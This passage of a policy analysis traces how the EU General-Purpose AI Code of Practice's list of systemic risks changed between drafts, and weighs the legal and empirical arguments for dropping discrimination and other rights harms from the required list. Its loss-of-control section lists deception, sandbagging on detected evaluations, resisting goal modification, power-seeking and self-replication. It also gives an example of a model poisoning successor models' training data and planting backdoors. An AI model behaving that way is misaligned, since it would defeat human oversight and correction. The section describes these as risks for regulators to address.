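The first reason only partly explains the change. In December the chairs had already listed "specific to high-impact capabilities" first among their published considerations, and they still selected discrimination. By March the test was the same, but they no longer thought discrimination passed it. The December definition did fit the test awkwardly, because it was about a model's tendencies and a fairly weak model can have a discriminatory tendency. The note doesn't explain what changed the chairs' minds. Survey responses, advice from the AI Office and lobbying by Google and Microsoft could each have contributed, but the public record doesn't show whether or how much each one did.

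The third draft still mentioned discrimination in several places. It was listed among the additional risks, "discriminatory bias" remained on the list of propensities that could be a source of systemic risk, and the new definition of manipulation mentioned exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or disability. However, signatories did not have to assess discrimination as a risk of its own.

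The chairs also made the additional list less demanding. The December draft committed signatories to "considering" the additional risks. The March draft required them to select another risk only if they could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. In making that judgment, they were to consider the list "as appropriate". Risk tiers became mandatory only for the four selected risks, because stakeholders had told the chairs that tiers might not be appropriate for others.

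The list was now divided into three groups based on the interests that Article 3(65) protects: public health, safety and public security; fundamental rights; and society as a whole. Surveillance, human agency and reliance on a small number of models no longer appeared by name. "Economic stability" was narrowed to "financial system stability". Freedom of expression appeared by name for the first time, as did "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content", the category closest to the first draft's disinformation risk.

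In a separate note, the chairs defended keeping an additional list. They wrote that many of these risks were important to consider, and that they wanted to avoid "locking in an inappropriately small set" of systemic risks at a time of high uncertainty. They also pointed out that signatories would have to document their selection of risks in the Model Report, which they send to the AI Office for each model. A developer that left out discrimination would at least have to record that choice.

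### The final list

The final version, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), calls the selected risks "specified systemic risks". It replaces the separate list of additional risks with five broad types of risk, again taken from the Act's definition, and gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they look for systemic risks beyond the four. The examples include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, democratic processes, and child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Risks to public mental health and risks from the concentration of power are new.

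"Will draw upon" leaves signatories less room to ignore the examples than "considering, as appropriate" does, but it still does not require them to conclude that any example is a systemic risk.

The chairs' statement on the Chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, does not explain any of the changes to the list. The chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but do not identify them. They also asked the Commission to make clear that the extra duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", which shows that they still held the view behind the March changes.

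The final definitions matter more than the names of the four risks, because a signatory builds its tests and risk tiers around them.

#### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

The final definition covers risks from enabling attacks or accidents that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. "Enabling" includes helping someone else cause the harm.

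The definition names two ways a model could do this. It could significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors, for example by helping someone with little training fix the mistakes that normally defeat amateurs. It could also significantly increase the impact that someone could achieve, for example by helping a trained team make a pathogen more transmissible. Researchers often call this added help "uplift" and measure it by comparing what people can do with and without the model. The definition covers materials as well as weapons, at every stage from design, development and acquisition to release, distribution and use.

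In the second draft, the chairs mentioned only weapons attacks, and their only example was lower barriers for malicious actors. They added accidents and greater impact in the third draft. In the final text, they added release, distribution and materials, and required the increase in impact to be significant. They explained these changes only with a general remark in the third draft that they had "refined and expanded" the risk descriptions.

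Including accidents widens the definition, since an accident needs no malicious actor. A laboratory might follow a model's bad advice and release something dangerous. But the definition gives developers little help in testing for accidents, because its reference to lower barriers for malicious actors concerns attacks.

The second draft also had a note protecting legitimate scientific research and beneficial uses. The chairs dropped it from the definition in the third draft. A related idea appears in the final Chapter's recitals, which encourage developers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

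#### Loss of control

The final text defines loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. These abilities are separate, so people might still be able to switch off a model whose goals they can no longer correct through further training. Because of the word "reliably", a model that obeys most of the time could still pose this risk.

The definition then gives possible causes:

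- Misalignment with human intent or values, where a model pursues something other than what people want.
- Self-reasoning, which the chairs explained in the third draft as a model's ability to reason about itself and its environment, including whether someone is evaluating it.
- Self-replication and self-improvement, where a model copies itself or makes itself more capable.
- Deception, which the third draft's glossary defined as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. One example was a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms.
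- Resistance to goal modification, and power-seeking.
- Autonomously creating or improving AI models or systems, which is what remains of the first draft's entry on automated AI research.

The chairs renamed "loss of control" to "loss of human oversight" in the second draft without giving a reason. They restored the original name in the third draft because stakeholders had found it clearer. The reversal is the only change to the four risks that the chairs attributed directly to feedback.

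The substance of the loss-of-control risk changed more gradually. The second draft described it as the "inability to oversee and control" powerful autonomous models, where this could threaten public safety or lead to other systemic risks. Its examples were evading oversight, a tendency to deceive, and automated AI research. In the third draft, the chairs added most of the behaviours in the final list and noted that loss of control could also result from technical failures, intentional changes to a model, or attempts to bypass its safeguards. They left these causes out of the final definition, along with the condition that the result be a large-scale threat. They also stopped describing the model as "autonomous", so the final definition starts from what people can no longer do rather than from the kind of model. They moved power-seeking into the definition from the third draft's list of propensities.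 The chairs gave no reasons for the final changes.

The third draft gives an example of how a developer might define a tier for this risk. At the unacceptable level, a model sabotages future models by poisoning their training data (adding examples that corrupt what they learn) and inserting hidden backdoors into the code that runs them. The chairs stressed that the example illustrated the structure of a tier and that they were not endorsing its content.

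#### Cyber offence

The final definition covers risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical systems such as power grids. The third draft's glossary counted phishing and ransomware as cyber-attacks, but a single crude phishing email written with a chatbot would fall outside the final definition because it is neither large-scale nor sophisticated.

Here too, the chairs used lower barriers and greater impact as the measure of how much a model contributes. They listed four kinds of help:

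- Automated vulnerability discovery, which means finding flaws in software.
- Exploit generation, which means writing code that takes advantage of a flaw.
- Operational use, which means using these tools in an actual attack.
- Attack scaling, which means running an attack against many targets at once.

The cyber definition changed less than the others. In the second draft, the chairs referred to "offensive cyber capabilities that could enable" large-scale attacks, and they did not list operational use among their examples until the third draft. In the final text they added the test of barriers and impact, which makes the definition much more like the CBRN one. They did not explain the addition, but it has a practical benefit. Professional security teams look for vulnerabilities every day, so a developer learns little from a model's ability to find them. It is more useful to know how much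 further an attacker gets with the model than without it.

The third draft's example of an unacceptable tier of cyber risk was far above this threshold. It described a model that could fully automate attacks at the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at or below the cost of human experts.

#### Harmful manipulation

The chairs rewrote the definition of the manipulation risk more than any other. The second draft defined it as large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, and gave election interference and coordinated campaigns that distort "public discourse, knowledge and behaviour" as examples. This shortened the first draft's entry and dropped its mentions of disinformation and trust in the media.

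The third draft changed the focus from society to individual decisions. It defined the risk as the targeted distortion of a person's behaviour, particularly through "multi-turn interactions" (conversations with several exchanges). The distortion had to lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm on a large scale. The examples were manipulation of "high-stakes decision makers", large-scale fraud, and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. Elections were no longer mentioned.

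This version also included an unusually strict test. As a guide, the risk existed unless a developer could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that a product built on the model could use the subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques described in the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The product maker's intentions did not matter. Probably no developer of a fluent chatbot could have ruled this out.

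In the final text, harmful manipulation means a "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe. The targets are either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the methods are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The chairs restored several things that the third draft had removed, including the reference to beliefs and the undermining of democratic processes and fundamental rights as a possible consequence. Because the definition covers beliefs, manipulation can count even if nobody has yet acted on it, so a campaign that convinces millions of people of a falsehood fits more easily than it did in March. The chairs also removed the strict test and the example of fraud.

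The definition covers either kind of target, so a model could qualify by helping to deceive one central banker or by influencing a whole electorate. The second draft had covered only manipulation at scale. Personalised targeting, which means adapting a message to what the manipulator knows about a particular person, is newly named as a method. The definition particularly concerns models that significantly enhance these abilities in extended conversations, or when people are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it.

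The chairs gave no specific reason for either rewrite. The mention of protected characteristics that they added in the third draft remains in the final text. It is the only reference to anything like discrimination in the four definitions that every signatory must apply.

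## The case for a short list tied to the most capable models

The chairs wanted a short list mainly because the first condition in the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. In their closing statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they called this condition the "core component" of the definition. On their reading, a harm that ordinary models cause just as readily is not a systemic risk under the Act, however serious it is.

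Defenders of the list also argued, on practical grounds, that developers should have to assess only risks they know how to test for. The chairs had included a version of this idea in the second draft, as a set of criteria for choosing risks.

### What "specific to" has to mean

The chairs did not spell out every step of the legal argument, but it needs four premises:

1. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities.
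2. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
3. A risk is not specific to those capabilities if less advanced models pose it to about the same degree.
4. Less advanced models pose discrimination, privacy violations and similar harms to about the same degree.

Premises 1 and 2 come almost word for word from Article 3 of the Act. Premise 3 depends on the meaning of "specific", and three academics, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe three ways to read it:

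- **By category.** Only the most advanced models pose this type of harm at all. Almost nothing would pass, because older models can also give some help with cyber-attacks or weapons.
- **By level.** The most advanced models make the harm significantly more likely or more severe. An old chatbot might give a would-be bioterrorist a little help, but the risk is systemic if a frontier model gives much more.
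- **By shared capability.** The most advanced models have the capability behind the risk, even if weaker models have it too. Ordinary text generation would count, so discrimination and large-scale false output could be systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the reading by level is legally correct. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, a matter of degree. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. Article 51 identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if every model that writes text had them. Their conclusion strongly supports the chairs because they reached it reluctantly. They think the Act is wrong to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models, and they criticise the Code for leaving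 fundamental rights off the required list.

The final Safety and Security Chapter is consistent with the reading by level. Under its recitals, signatories who are in doubt about the appendix on risks should interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk.

The European Commission took a similar view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code. It described systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models" and accepted that a provider can show its model poses no systemic risk by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

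That second point means only that a weak model cannot pose a systemic risk, not that a harm stops being systemic in a frontier model because weak models also cause it. To support the claim about frontier models, the chairs need premise 3 or the Commission's broader description of systemic risks, which is a paraphrase of the Act in an introductory paragraph.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on these provisions, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions can reasonably be read in more than one way. The chairs' reading is probably the best available, but a court could still reject it.

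### Whether weaker models cause the same harms

Premise 4 is a claim about how models behave, and the chairs offered no evidence for it in their closing statement. It is plausible in simple cases. For example, an old model that marks down women when ranking job applications can harm as many people as a new one, and the number of employers using it matters more than its capability.

But capability could matter indirectly. Employers may let a more capable model make decisions they would not have trusted to an older one, such as running a whole hiring process. The probability of large-scale discrimination would then rise with capability, and the risk could pass the test by level. CDT made a related argument in March 2025, that models above the Act's threshold would amplify existing risks through their scale as well as their new capabilities. Scale alone does not meet the Act's definition, so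 the argument depends on showing that the increase comes from capability.

Harmful manipulation, which stayed on the required list, raises the opposite problem. Hacker and colleagues group it with discrimination and false output as harms that a wide range of models can cause. The chairs' best answer is their final definition of manipulation, which particularly concerns models that significantly enhance someone's ability to persuade or deceive people, for example in long conversations. This definition emphasizes the part of the risk that grows with capability. The chairs could have tried to define discrimination in the same way, as a risk that frontier models make worse, but none of the published drafts did this.

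The reading by level also becomes awkward over time, because the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as models improve. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem", since a model can lose its classification when newer models overtake it, even though people use it in the same ways and it is just as dangerous. A risk could lose its classification in the same way. If many cheap models could one day help an amateur build a weapon as well as the best models can, the risk would no longer be specific to the frontier, even though the danger would have grown.

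The Code protects its four named risks from this problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the four as a "mandatory floor" that every provider following the Code must assess, while any other risk has to meet the Act's criteria, including specificity. The chairs therefore applied the narrow reading to the four risks once, when they wrote the list, but signatories must apply it each time they consider adding a risk.

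### The assumption of 5 to 15 developers

The chairs wrote the second draft on the assumption that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only a few models and providers. They warned that if this was wrong, they might have to change later drafts significantly, for example by adding tiers of commitments that focused on the models with the largest risks. By July 2025 they were giving a figure of about 5 to 15 providers, and said they had told the AI Office so "clearly and repeatedly". The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives the same range for the number of companies currently affected worldwide.

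The chairs expected few providers because they thought the definition concerned only capabilities at the frontier, so their figure is not independent support for that narrow reading.

Having only a few providers helps to justify demanding work on each risk, because large companies can afford expert testing that a start-up could not. But it doesn't clearly favour a short list, since those companies could also afford to assess a fifth or sixth risk. This argument for a short list works only if the number of providers grows, because each listed risk would then burden companies with far fewer resources.

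The chairs' main worry was that hundreds of models would soon exceed the Act's compute threshold. In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2025) called the assumption of few models and providers "a bad assumption". She wrote that she had expected AI to become low-energy since long before the arrival of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for training strong models cheaply. Cheaper training could let more companies reach the frontier, but if they also needed less compute to get there, some might stay below the threshold.

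The chairs asked the Commission to keep the group small and suggested four ways to do it:

- update the compute threshold
- set up a quick and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk
- explore thresholds based on something other than compute, such as capabilities
- publish enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier

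The guidelines of 18 July 2025 partly met the second request. A provider can submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that its model is not among the most advanced. It can also describe the model's size, training methods and expected use of tools. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so the case should be easier to make for a model just above it than for one that used ten times as much compute.

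A provider that contests the presumption has the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and the procedure sets no deadline for a decision. The provider also cannot avoid classification by arguing that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe, because the Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating.

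The number of covered providers therefore depends on how many contest the presumption and how readily the Commission agrees. The chairs could not control either factor when they wrote the Code.

### The tests for choosing risks

In the second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, the chairs listed the considerations they had used to choose the risks. They started with the Act's definition of systemic risk, including specificity and significant impact, and added four features that make a harm more dangerous: it happens quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse, or can be caused by a few people or events.

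They then added three practical considerations:

- **Coverage.** Major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk. The chairs' examples included the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and papers from the United Nations and the OECD.
- **Assessability.** Methods for assessing the risk exist or someone could reasonably develop them, and the model's developer can meaningfully apply them.
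- **Established practice.** Developers, scientists or others have already shown that they can assess some aspects of the risk.

These considerations make a reasonable case for a short list. A developer can start work at once on a risk that has accepted tests, and the AI Office can check and compare the results. For a risk without usable tests, the developer might write a few general paragraphs that do little to protect anyone. A short-staffed regulator can also examine four risks more closely than ten. In their closing statement, the chairs supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned that it needed many more technical experts, though they did not connect this to the length of the list.

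The chairs did not publish how each risk performed on each test. The table applies the main tests to cyber offence and large-scale illegal discrimination, as the second draft defined them. The table's judgements are open to argument.

| Test | Cyber offence | Large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Yes, better models can find and exploit more difficult flaws | Doubtful, since weaker models also discriminate |
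| Happens quickly | Yes, an automated attack can spread in hours | Usually not, because harm builds up over many decisions |
| Sets off further harms | Yes, through connected computer systems | Yes, through products built on the same model |
| Hard to reverse | Often, for example after a data theft | Partly, since a developer can correct the model but not every past decision |
| Few actors or events can cause great harm | Yes, a small group could attack a power grid | Partly, if many organisations rely on one biased model |
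| Coverage | Yes | Yes |
| Assessability | Yes | Partly |
| Established practice | Yes | Yes, mostly as bias research and not as part of safety frameworks |

Cyber offence passes every test and discrimination's results are mixed, but the practical tests separate them less than one might expect. Recital 110 covers both, listing offensive cyber capabilities and harmful bias among the risks that international approaches had identified.

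These risks differ more in how well a developer can assess them. A developer can give a model software with known flaws and count how many it finds and exploits. The developer can also test for bias, for example by asking the model to rank job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. But whether an employer breaks the law also depends on the employer's data, the product built on the model, and how staff use the results. According to the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), some defenders of the third draft used this point to argue that companies further down the value chain should deal with risks to rights, a position the letter opposes.

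This difference is real, but it does not rule discrimination out. The second draft allowed for risks that a developer could assess but not mitigate. The final Chapter also requires signatories to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the systems and other software that may incorporate the model. Cyber risk also depends on the wider system, because a model with access to hacking tools is more dangerous than one that can only write text.

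### Where the practical argument is weakest

The established-practice test favours risks that developers already track. Cyber offence passes if several companies have thresholds and tests for it, but a harm that developers have ignored can pass only if scientists or others have studied it. Counting outside research reduces this advantage, and discrimination can pass because academics have studied bias for years. But new or neglected harms are still at a disadvantage, however serious they might be.

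Opponents argued that the chairs' choices reflected existing company practice. In a joint letter hosted by CDT (2025), civil society participants quoted a defence of the third draft, which said the draft made compliance "as easy as possible" by using a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". They replied that Meta's and Google's frameworks left out bias and discrimination. If the list is based on existing frameworks, it cannot do much to change them.

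The established-practice test, which favours risks with proven methods of assessment, also fits poorly with the precautionary principle. In both the second draft and the final Chapter, signatories recognise the importance of that principle, especially for risks that scientists don't yet have enough data to assess fully. The chairs may have dealt with this by putting less certain risks outside the required list, where signatories still had to consider them, but that gives the least understood risks the weakest duties.

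The most serious weakness is that the chairs had included discrimination on the required list under these same practical tests, so the tests cannot explain why they removed it three months later. In March the chairs cited the focus on high-impact capabilities and the existence of other laws. The practical tests therefore supported the four remaining risks but did not determine which risks stayed on the list.

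The final Code also dropped the practical tests of coverage, assessability and established practice as formal criteria for a systemic risk. According to Hacker and colleagues, it takes its three essential characteristics from the Act's definition. Speed, difficulty of reversal and the other features from the second draft became contributing characteristics, along with dependence on a model's capabilities and on its reach. By July 2025, the case for a short list therefore rested mostly on the legal argument.

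### Whether the list belongs in guidelines

In the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the lists of risks and some of the tests might belong in its own guidelines, so that systemic risk would mean the same thing for every provider. If the list helps define the term but appears only in the Code, a provider could change what the term means for its own models by not signing.

Guidelines would have solved part of this problem, because they set out how the Commission will apply the Act to everyone. But the independent chairs would have lost control of the list, and the Commission could have changed it without going through the Code's drafting process. Guidelines also do not bind providers, so a company could still have challenged the list in court.

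The Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover which models are general-purpose, who counts as a provider, when open-source models are exempt, and how the Commission will enforce the rules. They have no section naming systemic risks. The Commission explained that the guidelines deal with the scope of the duties, while codes of practice set out specific measures for meeting them. It left the list of risks in the Code and addressed only the underlying definition, on which its position was close to the chairs'.

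It has been less consistent since. Its enforcement announcement in August 2026 added threats to fundamental rights to the Code's four risks. An announcement has less legal weight than guidelines, but this one does not fit well with the enforcement priorities the chairs had requested.

The AI Office could still influence the list without amending the Code. In the final Chapter's recitals, signatories agree to interpret the Chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act, and the Commission has said it will update its guidelines when necessary. Guidance on what "specific" means could therefore affect which further risks signatories have to treat as systemic. It would matter even more to providers that have not signed, because they must decide for themselves which risks the Act's definition covers and report to the Commission on how they intend to comply.

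## The case for naming harms to rights, children and democracy

Most of the organised criticism of the list came in the three weeks after the third draft, which had moved large-scale discrimination off the required list. CDT published its objections on 18 March 2025. A week later, current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reproduces their letter in full. Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Article 19, then sent the joint letter *Civil society's urgent warning*. BEUC and CAIDP submitted their own comments.

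The groups wanted the Code's signatories to have to assess discrimination, privacy violations, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and threats to democracy. Their joint letter described the third draft as a "downgrading" of such risks. That is accurate for discrimination, and for election interference, which the chairs had removed from the manipulation risk. But privacy and child sexual abuse material had never been on the required list, and the third draft only weakened the duty to consider them. For these two, the groups were asking for more than any draft had offered.

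Like the campaigners, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit that promotes the use of AI by companies, criticised the Code. Its *Code of Practice Position Paper* described a contradiction between the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and a Code that "prioritises existential risks".

### The wording of the Act

The critics' simplest argument was that the Act already names these harms. Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole next to public health and safety, and Recital 110 lists bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy.

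Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) wrote in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that Recital 110 comes "intentionally and almost entirely" from the Hiroshima code of conduct. Caroli had worked on the Act as a parliamentary staffer. The chairs had cited the Hiroshima code in December as a sign of international recognition, so it was hard for them to argue that bias and privacy lacked recognition.

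The best reply is that a recital cannot remove a condition set by an article, and Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Hiroshima wording is also fairly weak, because organisations "commit to devote attention to" the risks it lists. That is closer to the chairs' additional list than to compulsory assessment with risk tiers. I think this answers the claim that the recital obliges the drafters to put bias on the required list. It would not justify treating bias as never systemic, because the recital's example would then have no meaning.

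CDT also pointed out that the serious incidents providers must report include breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, and that Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own rules if technical standards do not deal with fundamental rights sufficiently. CDT called it "perplexing" that this failing could disqualify a standard but not a code. This is a good argument about how the Commission should have judged the Code, but it doesn't settle what counts as a systemic risk. The duty to report incidents, for example, concerns harm that has already happened.

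The lawmakers' letter carried more political weight because its signatories included Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, and the representative of the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the member states. They wrote that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the final deal, and that it was "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to narrow a law through a code of practice.

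The letter is good evidence of what several negotiators believed they had agreed, but courts interpret the adopted text and usually give little weight to what individual negotiators say about it afterwards. The Code also cannot formally narrow the Act, since Article 55 still applies to every provider. In practice, though, the lawmakers' concern was reasonable, because providers that sign benefit from enforcement that focuses on the Code.

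### Reach as a source of systemic risk

CDT's main legal objection was that the chairs had created a two-stage test. A model must first count as having systemic risk, and then each harm must be tied to the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT thought the first stage should be enough, because Recital 111 calls the thresholds "strong predictors" of systemic risk. In its view, a provider whose model crosses them should assess every serious harm that the model's scale could spread. The lawmakers similarly accused the drafters of confusing the criteria for selecting models with the risks those models pose.

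The strongest support for this broad reading is in Article 51. It lets the Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, training R1 took less computation than the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it on other criteria, such as its number of users. If DeepSeek then signed the Code as drafted in March, it could ignore bias and harmful content, even though the model's wide use would have been the reason for regulating it. The narrow reading does not easily explain why the Act would produce that result.

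Even so, the wording of Article 3(65) goes against the critics. It lists reach as one way a risk can have a significant impact on the Union market, and a risk must have that impact as well as being specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues accept this.

The lawmakers also drew an analogy with the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors. But as Hacker and colleagues point out, that law applies to platforms based on their number of users and does not limit systemic risk to the "most advanced" ones. The comparison probably weakens the lawmakers' case, since it suggests the EU knew how to write a rule based on reach alone.

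The critics' better argument works even on the narrow reading. CDT cited research on "dialect prejudice", which found that scaling up language models can make them more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even as they get better at understanding the dialect. If the most advanced models discriminate significantly more than weaker ones, discrimination is specific to them in the sense that Hacker and colleagues defend.

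This research isn't enough to prove the point, because a larger model does not necessarily have high-impact capabilities, and developers may have since reduced the prejudice through further training. But the chairs published no evidence against it.

Critics would also have to show an effect on the Union market. A chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime may harm that person badly without any visible market effect. Hacker and colleagues prefer to read "Union market" broadly, as a legal space with fundamental rights as a basic part, because Article 3(65) refers to an impact "due to" negative effects on those rights. They admit that the wording is not conclusive.

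### Harms that begin in the training data

Some of these harms start in pre-training, when a developer trains a model on a very large collection of text or images. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cited LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. The researchers could find it only because the dataset was open. Most developers keep their data closed, so outsiders usually cannot search or clean it. Stereotypes and personal data in the training material raise the same problem. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can test the tool, but it cannot change what the model learned.

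This argument is aimed at the chairs' claim that other laws deal better with such harms. CDT went through the laws that the chairs had named and found gaps in each:

| Law | Gap identified by CDT |
|---|---|
| AI Act rules on AI systems | A product can run on a frontier model and still fall outside the regulated categories. Makers of high-risk products must manage only the risks that they can reasonably reduce through their own design or technical information. |
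| General Data Protection Regulation | Authorities decide case by case whether the law covers a model, and developers largely choose their own safeguards. |
| Digital Services Act | The duty to assess risks applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. |
| Digital Markets Act | It covers only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. |

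CDT also pointed out that the third draft required developers to document how they checked their training data for bias and illegal images, but not to share this with the companies that build on their models. Those companies would have been responsible for harms whose source they knew little about. The appliedAI Institute similarly complained that risk documentation would go only to the AI Office, and warned that the uncertainty could discourage companies from adopting AI.

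The best argument against naming these harms is that many of them depend on how people use a model. The European policy committee of ACM, a large association of computing professionals, said that many measures in the first draft seemed to depend directly on deployment and particular uses, although the Code was for model providers (ACM Europe TPC, 2024). This is convincing for harms in hiring or lending, but much less so for sexual images of children, which are harmful in any product.

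The critics' case is weakened further because much less capable models can produce these images too. Hacker and colleagues cite "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs, as a severe harm from image models that are far from the frontier. Adding nudification to the required list would have bound only the few companies covered by the Safety and Security Chapter, not the makers of those models.

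But Hacker and colleagues also describe a case involving a frontier developer, xAI, whose model Grok produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on the social network X. xAI has signed the Safety and Security Chapter. The case supports the critics' view that developers of advanced models should have to look for this risk, although the spread of the images also depended on Grok's integration into X, which the Digital Services Act covers.

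The argument from training data is therefore a good answer to the chairs' reliance on other laws, because it shows that only the developer can take certain precautions. But it doesn't show that the harm is specific to high-impact capabilities, and that remains the legal obstacle.

### Whether developers can reduce these risks

Even if only developers can act, it would make little sense to require them to assess a risk they had no useful way to reduce. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk mentioned in the Act: disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. They published the results in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* on 14 November 2024, the same day as the first draft of the Code.

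For each of the four risks, including discrimination and harm to democratic processes, 70% to 86% of the experts agreed that assessing a model before release would be effective. For audits by outsiders before release, 62% to 87% agreed. Support was lower, at 51% to 78%, for thresholds set by a third party that would make a company stop development or deployment, but a majority still agreed for every risk.

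The experts distinguished more between the risks in their written comments. Several thought assessments before release would work better for CBRN risks and attacks on infrastructure, which are more concrete and easier to test for, than for gradual effects on democracy. Many thought carefully selecting training data would help against bias, and some called it a fundamental step, which fits the argument about pre-training. They were more doubtful that it would protect democratic processes. Some warned that filtering data takes a lot of work and could make the model less capable.

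Uuk and colleagues surveyed experts about the effects they expected from the measures, and did not test the measures themselves. They told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. A voluntary Code with a new regulator doesn't meet those assumptions. Only a quarter of the 303 experts approached completed the survey, and people from industry made up 8% of respondents, compared with 17% of those approached. The survey covered models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are now old. Still, it is reasonable evidence against the idea that developers can do nothing about discrimination.

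The drafters probably knew of this work. Marta Ziosi, vice-chair of the group responsible for the list of risks, was among the respondents. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair for transparency and copyright, co-wrote the paper, though according to the paper the project began before his role in the Code and was unconnected to it.

More recent evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts run over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. For nearly all of the 24 risks, the median expert considered developers of general-purpose AI "highly" or "primarily" responsible for addressing them. This supports the critics, who did not want developers to pass these risks on to the companies that use their models. But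 the study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and contribution to the harm, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that a developer can fix the problem.

The experts also rated how severe each risk would be over the next five years if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. False or misleading information came fifth, with an average of 3.44 out of 5, slightly below weapons and cyber-attacks at 3.49. Discrimination was not in the top five. When each expert picked three main concerns, 22% included disinformation and influence, the third most common choice.

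These results make the case for naming harms to democracy look quite different from the case for naming discrimination. Experts seem more worried about false information than about bias, and developers appear to have better tools against bias. Disinformation campaigns could fall under harmful manipulation, but the false information that came fifth in the study is the kind that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently, which nothing on the required list clearly covers.

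Saeri and colleagues used a severity scale that may also underrate the harm of discrimination. The scale ran up to catastrophes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It included harm to rights and institutions, but the researchers acknowledge that experts may have focused on the harms that were easiest to quantify. Even a high rating would not show that a risk meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, because the researchers did not ask whether the risks were specific to frontier models.

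### Whether developers would ignore an optional list

The groups expected developers to skip any risk that they did not have to assess. CDT argued that the third draft discouraged them from looking for additional risks, because a developer could set one aside by deciding that it was not specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer would then not have to set tiers for that risk, so there would be, for example, no defined level of discrimination at which it would withhold the model. External assessors examined only the risks that the developer had identified, so they would not have to check whether it had left any out. The joint letter said that this replaced an investigation of risks with a selection by the companies themselves.

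WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, argued on 28 March 2025 that developers should not be the only ones to decide which systemic risks they assess. CAIDP wanted the chairs to replace phrases such as "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to". It also thought making these assessments optional contradicted Article 56(4), under which a code must take account of the people AI affects.

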